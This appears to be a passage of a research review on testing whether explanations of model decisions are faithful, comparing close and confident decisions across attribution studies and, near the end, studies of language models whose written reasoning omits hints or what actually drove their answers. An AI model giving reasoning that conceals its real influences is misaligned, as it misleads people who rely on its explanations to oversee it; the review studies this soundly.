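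To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC, which they calculate from those two mention rates and which does not depend on the number of flips. In this example, it is 0.80 for both groups. But flips still determine which words count as important, so on a close question an explanation can score lower for sensibly leaving out a word worth 0.3 units. Relying on flips therefore biases this score against explanations of close decisions, whereas in removal tests it biases the score in their favour.

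### Measuring in log-odds

One alternative is to measure the fall in log-odds, which is 1 unit in both of the original cases. Researchers who study the internals of language models often do this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace parts of a model's internal activity, recommends measuring differences in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds. According to the guide, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities therefore exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

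Taking the logarithm of the probability does not make scores comparable at every confidence level, because the logarithm barely changes near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a prediction that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The logit rises by 9.22, but the logarithm of the probability rises by only 0.01. Raw probability has a similar problem near zero, which can affect a large part of a dataset. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) measures language models' moral judgements in log-odds because the models gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 in 59% of its examples, where changes in probability would have been negligible.

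These experiments mostly concern a model's internal parts, and the case for log-odds is weaker for input features. The parts of a language model add their contributions, so equal contributions change the logits by roughly equal amounts. Words in a sentence interact, however, so a word that contributes 1 unit in one review may contribute 3 in another.

Log-odds can also exaggerate drops in confidence on confident decisions. If removing several words garbles a text so badly that the model falls back to 50%, the log-odds drops by 4.6 for a decision that started at 0.990 and by 0.2 for one that started at 0.55. The explanation of the confident decision would score 23 times as high, although the drop shows only that the text no longer makes sense. The patching guide warns of a similar false positive, in which damage to the model looks like a meaningful effect. An auditor who uses log-odds therefore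 has to remove few enough words to keep the input realistic.

### What the explanation claims

A more basic objection is that the two explanations in the original example are not equally right. Without the feature, the decision at 0.55 would have gone the other way, but the one at 0.990 would have been the same. If an explanation claims that the outcome depended on the named feature, a higher score for the close decision is accurate.

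Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test different claims that an explanation might make. Shanklin and colleagues extend this point to eight criteria, which they rewrite in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. Three of the eight belong with comprehensiveness, three with sufficiency, and the other two test whether attribution scores predict the changes in output. Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight are versions of the requirement that an explanation be accurate, which is incomplete until someone says what the explanation claims. The choice of criterion should then depend on what the explanation is for.

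On this view, the claim "the model gave this feature substantial weight" should be tested with a log-odds score, and the claim "this feature decided the outcome" with a flip test. Few confident decisions are likely to have a single deciding feature, so a low flip rate on them would reflect the decisions themselves rather than a fault in the explanations.

Their mathematics also contains a warning for anyone comparing margins. They count a rewritten criterion as equivalent to the original if it ranks all explanations of the same input in the same order. The scores may differ by a scale and a shift that change from one input to the next:

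rewritten score = a × original score + b, with a > 0

Here a and b can depend on the input and the model but not on the explanation. Two criteria that are equivalent in this sense always rank explanations of a single applicant's refusal in the same order, but they can give different results on whether explanations are better for close refusals or clear ones.

Using log-odds doesn't settle every disagreement either. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing which reasons to give for a credit refusal. It takes the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference profile and divides it among the possible reasons. They imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 units together but nothing separately. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure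 splits the 4 units equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed problems would remove all 4 units.

Whether a flip test can detect this depends on how close the decision is. If the applicant is 2 units over the threshold, correcting any one of the four problems would reverse the refusal, so all four look equally important. If the applicant is 3.5 units over, only correcting one of the two unnamed problems would reverse it, so the test distinguishes them from the named ones.

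Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile near the decision boundary, because a refusal notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. This choice affects close decisions most. With a refusal threshold of 0.30 and a reference applicant at 0.29, the contributions must add up to 0.10 log-odds units for someone refused at 0.31 and 2.63 for someone refused at 0.85. The total of 0.10 may come from large contributions that cancel out, but if the contributions are all small, a slight change in the reference could change which reasons come first.

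### Which scores can be compared across margins

Falls in log-odds can show whether explanations are worse on close decisions, if the altered inputs stay realistic and the claim is about how much weight the model gave a feature. Raw comprehensiveness, sufficiency and flip rates aren't enough on their own. Normalised AOPC is reliable for measuring how often a method finds the best possible ranking at each margin, but less reliable for comparing scores in the middle of the range.

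Comparing two explanations of the same input avoids much of the difficulty. If removing one explanation's features lowers the log-odds more than removing the other's, it also lowers the probability more, whatever the model's initial confidence. An auditor can therefore check whether one method beats another as often on close decisions as on easy ones. Each comparison is as noisy as any other single-input score, but the noise can average out over many inputs.

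This works for a single removal, but not for the usual average over several. Suppose explanation A lowers the log-odds by 1 after the first removal and by a total of 5 after the second, while explanation B lowers them by 2 and then by a total of 3.5. If the model starts at a probability of 0.55, the average fall in probability is larger for B (0.46) than for A (0.39). If it starts at 0.99, the average fall is larger for A (0.30) than for B (0.15). A benchmark that averages over several removals, as ERASER does, could therefore show the better method changing with the margin when only the starting probability has changed.

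The direction of an effect can also be compared across confidence levels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, remove the feature with the largest attribution score and check only whether the model's confidence moves the way the score's sign implies. A fall of 0.017 counts the same as a fall of 0.24. Raw attention weights are always positive, so they failed the test whenever the feature with the most weight had reduced the model's confidence. This happened for 31% of Yelp reviews and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying the weights by their gradients cut these failures to 2% and 6%.

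Liu and colleagues found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were nearly the same for explanations with the wrong sign as for those with the right one. But their test doesn't check whether the size of an attribution is right, or whether the features ranked below the top one are correct. It may also be harder to pass on close decisions, where strong features are more likely to point in both directions. That would be a real difference in the explanations and not a result of the scale, because a method that can't represent evidence against the prediction leaves out more of what the model relied on when there is more of that evidence.

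## What attribution studies find on certain and uncertain inputs

Attribution methods have weaknesses on both close and confident decisions, so their explanations could be less faithful on either kind or on both. Most experiments that compare certain with uncertain inputs measured stability or plausibility rather than faithfulness, so they can't show which is the case.

### Errors near the boundary

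Suppose an applicant's score depends mainly on two features. A missed payment adds 1.6 to the log-odds of refusal and long employment subtracts 1.5, which leaves the applicant 0.1 over the threshold for refusal. An explanation that underestimates the missed payment's contribution by 0.2 will rank employment first, and its scores will add up to an approval. If the missed payment had added 3, the same error would have changed neither the ranking nor the implied decision.

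With only two strong features, a decision is close exactly when they are nearly tied. The link is weaker with ten features, because five reasons for refusal and five against can cancel out even if no two are the same size. A clear refusal can also have several equally strong reasons, which a small error would reorder just as easily. A notice that lists only reasons for refusal avoids the tie in the example, because long employment would never appear on it.

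LIME can also be unstable near the decision boundary because its explanations vary between runs on the same model. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, tested this using diabetes records and synthetic data. For each input, they also searched for the nearest point on the boundary and explained the model's output there. In 94% of cases, explanations varied more between runs at the boundary point than at the input itself.

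Madaan and colleagues found that instability was often high when an input had several boundary points at nearly the same distance. The boundary can run in a different direction at each of these points, and LIME's random copies of the input land near different points on different runs. They therefore predicted that an explanation would be stable if the second-nearest boundary point was at least 5% further away than the nearest. They tested this rule on LIME and KernelSHAP. On average, 89.2% of the explanations predicted to be stable were stable, and the rule correctly identified 95.1% of all stable explanations.

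The rule compares two distances, so an applicant's distance from the boundary doesn't by itself determine whether they pass. The result also depends on how the software searches. A logistic regression has a flat boundary with a single nearest point, but on the diabetes data the search still found an average of 3.67 boundary points within 5% of the shortest distance. The distances are also measured between inputs, so an input very near the boundary can still have a wide output margin if the model's output changes steeply.

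### Flat outputs far from the boundary

When a classifier is nearly certain, its probability barely responds to changes in the input. In a model that adds up log-odds, the slope of the probability with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.248 at a probability of 0.55 and 0.0099 at 0.990. Gradients at the confident input are therefore 25 times smaller. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, but random errors that were too small to change the order on the close decision may now exceed the gaps between scores.

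Integrated gradients adds up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so it doesn't rely only on the flat end, but it can still go wrong on confident decisions. Suppose the baseline has a probability of 0.5. One feature adds 4 units of log-odds along the first half of the path, raising the probability to 0.982. Another adds 4 units along the second half, raising it to 0.9997. Integrated gradients scores the first feature 0.482 and the second 0.018, yet removing either one from the full input would lower the probability by 0.018. If each feature had added only 0.1 units, the two scores would have been almost equal. Calculating the scores in log-odds would fix this example, because each feature would then score 4.

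LIME can fail more completely on inputs far from the decision boundary. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that the altered copies around such an input may all get the same class. If LIME uses only the predicted classes, it then has no differences to explain and the explanation is empty. If it uses probabilities, these will still differ slightly between copies.

### Explaining the nearest point on the boundary

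ExpProof is a cryptographic system that lets a bank prove it ran an explanation method correctly on a particular model, without revealing the model. One of the methods it supports, BorderLIME, avoids empty explanations by moving to the model's decision boundary. It starts at the input and takes equal steps in several random directions until the predicted class changes. It then runs LIME at the closest point it found with the opposite class.

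Yadav and colleagues use the same step length for every input, set to the shortest distance at which any input's prediction could change. A very confident input may therefore need many steps to reach the boundary. The search ends after a fixed number of steps, so it can stop before it gets there, which would bring back the original problem for the inputs that BorderLIME was meant to help.

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) had already argued for this approach in general in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*. They think an explanation of a classifier should depend only on its decision boundary. They argue that someone refused a mortgage may not care what would have lowered their estimated default risk from 0.62 to 0.61, but will care what would have changed the bank's decision. Classifiers' probabilities are also often poorly calibrated, meaning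 they don't match how often the predictions are right.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues' method picks the nearest training examples with the opposite class and draws a line from the input to each of them. It repeatedly halves each line to find where the class changes, and keeps the crossing closest to the input. It then fits a linear model to artificial examples on both sides of that crossing. On standard tabular datasets, it approximated the nearest part of the decision boundary better than LIME did. The method was designed to do this, so the result supports it only if an explanation ought to describe the boundary.

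For a close decision, it makes little difference which point is explained, because the input is already near the boundary. But for an applicant refused at 0.85, the nearest approved point could be someone with the same debts but no bankruptcy. An explanation of the model at that point might name debts as the main reason, even though the bankruptcy contributed most to this applicant's score. It could accurately describe what separates approval from refusal near that point and still be wrong about what the model relied on for this applicant. It might also be less stable, since LIME's explanations varied so much at boundary points in Madaan and colleagues' experiment. A lender would also have to search using its operating threshold, or the method would explain a boundary at 0.5 that the lender doesn't use.

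### A direct comparison of faithfulness

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), compared the faithfulness of explanations on certain and uncertain inputs. They used three tabular datasets: Adult (incomes), COMPAS (reoffending) and a set of breast cancer diagnoses. On each, they repeatedly retrained gradient-boosted trees and neural networks with different starting values and different parts of the training data. They explained the trees with exact Shapley values (the scores that SHAP approximates), TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, and the neural networks with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

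They call the uncertain inputs "out-of-distribution", meaning that the retrained models disagreed unusually strongly on them or that the models' average prediction was unusually close to 0.5. A value is "unusual" if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the nearer quartile. "Out-of-distribution" normally means unlike the training data.

This rule may classify few close decisions as uncertain. Suppose the middle half of inputs have average predictions between 0.30 and 0.45 away from 0.5. The cutoff is then 0.30 − 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, so predictions between 0.425 and 0.575 count as uncertain. If the middle half are between 0.20 and 0.45 away, the cutoff is negative, so no decision is close enough to qualify and the uncertain group contains only inputs on which the models disagreed.

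Attributions were clearly less stable on uncertain inputs. On the Adult dataset, the variance of exact Shapley values between retrained models rose from 0.07 on certain inputs to 0.39 on uncertain ones (in thousandths), and the variance of integrated gradients rose from 20.00 to 46.48. SmoothGrad was an exception, with its variance falling slightly from 20.35 to 19.97.

For SHAP, part of this increase follows from how the scores are defined. They add up to the output minus the base value, so retrained models that give an applicant different outputs must also give different scores, unless their base values differ by the same amounts. Shaikhina and colleagues selected inputs partly because the predictions varied, then found that the explanations varied too.

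Faithfulness here is the correlation, within one input, between each feature's score and the change in the prediction when that feature is removed. This correlation stays the same if all the effects shrink by the same factor, so it avoids the bias that makes falls in probability hard to compare between confidence levels. The table shows the average for inputs where the model is certain, then for those where it is uncertain.

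| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.00, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.04 | Not reported |
| TreeSHAP | 0.00, −0.01 | −0.01, −0.04 | −0.03, −0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.01, −0.04 | −0.03, −0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, −0.11 | −0.02, 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00, −0.02 | 0.00, 0.05 | −0.02, 0.03 |

Faithfulness was lower on uncertain inputs in nine of the 14 comparisons, higher in three and unchanged in two. Most of the differences were tiny. Some of those on Adult were statistically significant, but even a difference of 0.01 can be significant with enough inputs.

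The scores were also near zero on inputs where the model was certain, which is a more serious problem. If a model simply adds up its features' effects, exact Shapley values equal the effect of replacing each feature with its baseline, and the correlation is 1. Boosted trees are more complicated, but an average of 0.00 is what random scores would produce. The standard deviation on Adult was 0.24, compared with about 0.30 for random scores on its 12 features. Either the explanations were unfaithful everywhere or this test couldn't detect faithful ones. Either way, the experiment can't show whether good explanations get worse as uncertainty rises.

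Shaikhina and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in faithfulness were "less pronounced" than those in their other measures. But they still summarise the explanations of uncertain inputs as less faithful, and strongly advise against using existing attribution methods on those inputs. That advice rests mostly on stability, complexity (which is higher when an explanation spreads its scores over more features), and how steadily the model's performance improved as they added features in order of importance.

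They also proved a useful result about averaging. If f̄ is the average of B models, its Shapley values are the averages of theirs:

φ(f̄) = (φ(f₁) + φ(f₂) + … + φ(f_B)) / B

Suppose a short credit history has an attribution score of 0.10 in one model, −0.06 in a second and 0.02 in a third, for an average of 0.02. A lender that makes decisions with the average of the three models can accurately report 0.02, and retraining will usually change this figure less than it changes any one model's score. If a lender uses only the first model, reporting 0.02 would be inaccurate despite the figure's stability, because the score in that model is 0.10.

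### Models that agree on the answer but not on the reasons

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), asked whether the people whose predictions are uncertain are also the people whose explanations change when a company retrains its model. For each of two credit datasets and one car insurance claims dataset, they trained 100 neural networks that differed only in their random seeds. They also kept the best 36 of 1,224 models of different types and settings. They then calculated SHAP-style explanations for 1,000 people per dataset, using the same random samples for every model so that any disagreement between explanations came from the models.

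If a company switched between two models that were about equally good, the chance that a person's top three features or their directions would change was over 35% in every setting. On a dataset of credit card customers, it was 51.1% for models that differed only in their seeds and 79.4% for models of different types. The chance that at least one of the top three features would switch between counting for and against someone was 2.3% for models with different seeds and 36.5% for models of different types.

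Epistemic uncertainty was a poor predictor of whose explanations would differ between models. Brunet and colleagues compared it with the share of each person's top five features that two models agreed on, including the direction of each feature's effect. A negative correlation means that explanations agreed less when the models' predictions were more uncertain. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 on the credit card and insurance data, and from −0.34 to −0.58 on Give Me Some Credit. Even −0.58 corresponds to only about a third of the variation in people's ranks.

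Models can make the same prediction using different features. Suppose income and credit limit nearly always rise and fall together, and one model puts all its weight on income while another puts the same weight on credit limit. The two models will agree on almost everyone's score, so epistemic uncertainty will be low, but their explanations will name different features. For simple linear models, Brunet and colleagues show that the stronger the correlation between two features, the more their weights can vary among nearly equivalent models, and the more easily a weight can change sign.

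Both explanations in this example are faithful, because the models rely on different features. Brunet and colleagues recognise that disagreement may be a consequence of accurate explanations. The disagreement is still a problem for an applicant who acts on the stated reason and then reapplies after the lender has retrained its model. But it doesn't support measuring faithfulness separately for uncertain inputs. It is also weak evidence about margins, because epistemic uncertainty can be high or low at any distance from the threshold.

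### Rerunning SHAP on confident predictions

If two runs of an explanation method estimate the same scores for the same model and get different answers, at least one of them is wrong. This kind of instability is therefore evidence of error, but it doesn't show whether the scores both runs are estimating would pass a faithfulness test.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times per input on fixed models, across four datasets and five model types. SHAP fills in the features it treats as absent with values from a sample of other people's records, and each run drew a new sample of 100. In a credit example, a model gave an applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk. The main reasons were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, current account status and credit history in another. This applicant was an extreme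 case, since for the median applicant in that dataset, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Hwang and colleagues then compared uncertain predictions (between 0.4 and 0.6) with confident ones (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). Explanations generally varied more for the uncertain predictions. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, feature rankings changed more for the confident predictions in several types of model.

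They suggest that flat attributions may be responsible. If a prediction's scores are all small and close together, slight random errors can reorder them. This is plausible because only 6.7% of the borrowers in the dataset had serious payment problems. If the model's average prediction is also 0.067, the SHAP scores for a borrower predicted at 0.03 add up to −0.037 across ten features, while those for a borrower at 0.50 add up to 0.433. The model is confident about the borrower at 0.03, but that borrower is also very ordinary, so there is little for the scores to explain. SHAP scores grow with the prediction's distance from the base value, here the average prediction, which can be far from the operating threshold. Hwang and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the imbalance between good and bad borrowers is the cause.

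Brunet and colleagues found the clearest link between uncertainty and disagreement on this same dataset, but the two results are compatible. Brunet and colleagues changed the model and kept SHAP's random samples fixed, while Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the samples. Retrained models that disagree about a borrower's risk will usually have different SHAP scores for that borrower. A fixed model can still produce unreliable feature rankings for the many borrowers whose SHAP scores are all tiny.

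Neither group of predictions necessarily contains the close decisions. If a lender using this dataset refused anyone with a predicted risk above 0.10, the decision on a borrower at 0.09 would be close, but Hwang and colleagues would count the prediction as certain.

The size of the problem also depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues compared runs with a benchmark for random variation. Almost no pair of runs exceeded it in the overall distance between scores. But for one neural network on Give Me Some Credit, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of comparisons that exceeded the benchmark on the top three features from 49% to 19%.

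One way to get stable explanations with less computation is to replace the random sample with 100 typical profiles, which a clustering method constructs from the training data. This greatly reduced the differences between runs. Hwang and colleagues compared the results with SHAP scores calculated from the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full calculation by more than the benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. Other references are also legitimate, because a different background defines different correct scores. But for a lender that wants scores relative to its actual customers, the typical profiles would give consistent rankings that are usually wrong.

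### Rejecting explanations of uncertain predictions

If explanations of uncertain predictions are unreliable, software could withhold them. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing so when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user instead that the model lacks training data. When epistemic uncertainty is low, the user gets a counterfactual (a similar example with a different outcome) if aleatoric uncertainty is high, and SHAP scores if it is low.

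To test the choice between types, they measured how much SHAP scores changed under tiny changes to the input, on ten tabular datasets. For an input x with scores φ(x), they calculated

L(x) = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over 30 random inputs x′ within a distance of 0.1. A high value means an unstable explanation. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty in three ways, which gives 30 correlations with L(x).

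In 27 of them, explanations were less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.68. This is some of the most relevant evidence on close decisions in these studies, at least for a threshold of 0.5, because two-class aleatoric uncertainty is highest when every model gives both classes equal probability.

It is still evidence about stability, and a large L(x) on a close decision could come from a faithful explanation of a model whose output is steep there. In the log-odds example above, the probability curve was 25 times as steep at 0.55 as at 0.990.

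Zhu and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. For two of the three methods of estimating uncertainty, this made the link between aleatoric uncertainty and instability clearer on most datasets. On a wine dataset, one of the correlations went from −0.31 to 0.52. For the third method, which uses an ensemble of models, the correlation rose on four datasets and fell on five, including a fall from 0.36 to 0.07 on breast cancer data.

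These figures don't show that the rejected explanations were unfaithful. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples of rejection, SHAP attributed a glass sample's classification mainly to its barium content and refractive index. The sample looked unlike anything in the training data on those two features, so they conclude that the explanation should be rejected. But the model may well have relied on those features, in which case the explanation was faithful and the model's reasoning was poor, which a reviewer would want to know.

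Rejection would also remove explanations that people are entitled to. An American lender that refuses someone with an unusual employment record must still give the principal reasons, even if the model had little data on similar people. Shaikhina and colleagues suggest a milder approach, showing how uncertain each score is. A notice could give the reasons and add that they varied between retrained models.

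An auditor would have to count the rejected cases too. If explanations score 0.30 on 70% of inputs and 0.10 on the rest, withholding the worse 30% raises the published average from 0.24 to 0.30 without improving any explanation. Rejecting inputs with high epistemic uncertainty would also keep any close decisions on which the models agree.

### Noise and plausibility in text

Evidence from language models is also mixed. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) trained five small language models to classify film reviews, tweets and hateful posts. They added seven kinds of noise to the texts, including typos, synonyms and masked words. They explained the models' outputs with four gradient-based methods and measured plausibility, here meaning how closely the highest-scoring words matched those that people had marked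 as important.

The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the plausibility of its explanations varied by dataset. On the original texts, the correlations were mostly negative for film reviews (−0.37 to 0.12), but positive for every model and method on tweets (0.18 to 0.25) and hateful posts (0.21 to 0.57). With noisy texts included, all the correlations for film reviews were negative, while the others stayed positive but were mostly weaker.

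The film-review results come from only 62 texts, so a correlation of −0.2 before noise is added could easily be due to chance. For the other two datasets, Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on untidy online writing may get better at picking out the important words when they are uncertain. The researchers calculated these correlations only for texts that the models classified correctly, which leaves out confident errors.

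Plausible explanations can be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter showed, so these correlations can't be read as results about faithfulness. Marjanović and colleagues partly defend their measure. When they started by altering the words that people had marked, accuracy usually fell faster than when they chose words at random or by the model's gradients. This suggests that the models generally relied on the marked words, but not that they relied on them equally for certain and uncertain texts, which a comparison of faithfulness would need.

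### The evidence by type of measurement

The table lists the comparisons by what each one measured. Only the one by Shaikhina and colleagues measured faithfulness on certain and uncertain inputs, and it split the inputs into two groups instead of tracking faithfulness across the range of margins.

| Study | Uncertain or close inputs | What varied | What the study measured | Result on those inputs |
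|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikhina and colleagues | Unusual disagreement between models, or predictions unusually near 0.5 | Features removed one at a time | Faithfulness | Near zero in both groups; lower in 9 of 14 comparisons |
| Shaikhina and colleagues | The same | Training data and starting values | Stability | Less stable in 13 of 14 comparisons |
| Brunet and colleagues | High epistemic uncertainty | Random seed or type of model | Stability | Clearly less stable on one of three datasets |
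| Hwang and colleagues | Probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 | SHAP's random sample | Stability | Generally less stable; reversed for several models on one dataset |
| Zhu and colleagues | High aleatoric uncertainty | Tiny changes to the input | Stability | Less stable in 27 of 30 comparisons |
| Madaan and colleagues | Nearest point on the decision boundary | Random runs of LIME | Stability | Less stable in 94% of cases |
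| Marjanović and colleagues | High uncertainty about a text | Noise in the text | Plausibility | Higher on two datasets, mostly lower on one |

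## What studies of language models' own explanations find on hard questions

Research on self-explanations usually sorts questions by difficulty, often measured by how frequently a model gets them right, and rarely by margin. Difficulty and margin are related, because a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must be unsure about many questions in a test where it gets only 58% right. But an overconfident model could get 58% right while giving each of its answers a probability of 0.95, in which case none of its decisions would be close.

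A narrow margin between two answers doesn't always mean the question was hard for the model. TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to catch common misconceptions, includes one asking for an ethnic group whose members love dancing. One wrong option is "The Irish" and another is a full sentence making the same claim. A model that strongly favors this answer might split its probability almost equally between the two options, leaving a tiny margin even though they mean the same thing.

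The models in these studies are also less capable than those in use in December 2026. Several experiments used open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The newest models studied, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, were in use by the middle of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Questions that were hard for the older models may be easy for current ones, so the percentages probably don't apply to current models, even if the relationship with difficulty does.

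### Unfaithful reasoning on hard logic questions

Shen and colleagues found more unfaithful chains of thought on hard questions than on easy ones. Their benchmark contains 1,183 expert-labelled chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, the experts labelled 18.18% of the chains for easy questions unfaithful, compared with 38.25% for hard ones. If each group contained about 100 chains, the standard error of this difference would be about 6 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

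The results for medium questions are less clear. Shen and colleagues write that both very easy and very hard problems have higher rates of unfaithfulness, which implies that the rate is lowest in the middle. But they show the middle only on a graph, without giving a number, and in the caption they write that unfaithfulness increases with difficulty. They also don't explain how they sorted the questions. The rate for medium questions matters here because close decisions could be most common among them.

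Wrong answers may account for part of the gap. Across the benchmark's four datasets, 185 of the 790 chains that led to correct answers were unfaithful (23%), compared with 204 of the 393 that led to wrong ones (52%). If those rates held at every level of difficulty, a fall in accuracy from 90% on easy questions to 48% on hard ones would by itself raise the unfaithful share from 26% to 38%.

The gap in faithfulness between right and wrong answers varies by model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Claude 4.6's explanations scored 0.47 lower on faithfulness when its answer was wrong than when it was right. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut this gap to 0.09. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1, the gap was never more than 0.05.

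The labels in Shen and colleagues' benchmark are also open to question. Nobody can read a model's reasoning directly, so two experts looked for signs in the text that the model had made up its reasons after choosing an answer, or that the argument had gaps or contradictions. The most common sign, a skipped step, accounted for 24% of unfaithful cases. Hard questions need more steps, so there are more to skip. Leaving one out doesn't prove that the rest of the text misreports what the model relied on. In one case, the model correctly traced the word "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and concluded that it never stood for a longer phrase. The experts labelled this explanation unfaithful because it overturned its earlier reasoning without saying why, although the conclusion follows from the etymology.

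The experts agreed closely on their final labels, but only after discussing disputed chains and discarding those they couldn't settle. The discarded chains may have included some of the most ambiguous ones.

A different sign of unfaithfulness is more relevant to close decisions, where the model is more uncertain. In about 20% of unfaithful cases, the chain of thought dwelt on reasons for the chosen answer and neglected the alternatives, which Shen and colleagues describe as concealing the model's "genuine uncertainty". Measuring how often this happens at each decision margin would test whether explanations of close decisions are more one-sided.

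### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took correct solutions that a model had written in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or carry it through to a wrong answer.

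The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives each model's normal accuracy, followed by the share of continuations that carried the error through.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
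| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

For all three models, errors carried through more often on the datasets where accuracy was lower. Jia and Mu treat DeepSeek as an exception because it carried through fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K, but it was also more accurate on MMLU. DeepSeek's rates were low overall, probably because its training in step-by-step reasoning taught it to check its work.

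The three datasets differ in more than difficulty, and Jia and Mu used numerical errors on GSM8K but false statements on the other two. When they tried false statements on GSM8K, only 6.5% carried through, so the type of error doesn't explain Gemma's low rate there. Their best evidence is the comparison between MMLU subjects, because every MMLU question has four options and they introduced the same types of error throughout. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

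The gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is less certain. When two people relabelled a random sample by hand, the rate for BIG-Bench Hard fell from 44% to 24%, compared with 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. The software had sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

These results seem to contradict Shen and colleagues', because the written reasoning influenced the answer more on harder questions. But causal influence is only one part of faithfulness. A model might work out 12 × 7 internally and write down 84. If someone changes the 84 to 89 and the model still reaches the right answer, the original text accurately reported the model's work, even though the answer didn't depend on it. On a hard question, the text might determine the answer yet leave out what led the model to that line of argument, such as a remark by the user. Jia and Mu limit their claim to the text's effect on the answer.

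Differences in margin could also produce this pattern. As in other flip tests, the same influence is more likely to change the answer when the decision is close, and close decisions may be more common on hard questions. Measuring the fall in log-odds would show whether the text has more influence on hard questions. The experiment also can't show what happens on confident errors, because it used only questions the model had answered correctly.

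*Reasoning Theater* (2026) examines when a model settles on its answer. It uses probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, to predict the final answer while the model is still writing. On MMLU, the probes could predict it well before a reader of the text could. On harder questions, the probes and the text revealed the answer at more similar rates. If a model has already settled on an answer, text that appears to weigh the options does not reflect what the model is doing. In that respect, explanations could be less faithful on easy questions than on hard ones.

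On hard questions, too, much of the reasoning can come after the model has settled on an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that 32–67% of the reasoning on hard benchmarks came after the predicted answer had changed for the last time.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to repeat the early predictions on one 7-billion-parameter model and failed. The researchers probed the model just before it first mentioned an option that it would later reject. The probe identified that option 79% of the time but the final answer only 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some probes may therefore detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. The researchers used a smaller model and a different probe, and they don't think their result contradicts the earlier one.

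### Hint tests score only answers that changed

Hint tests check whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

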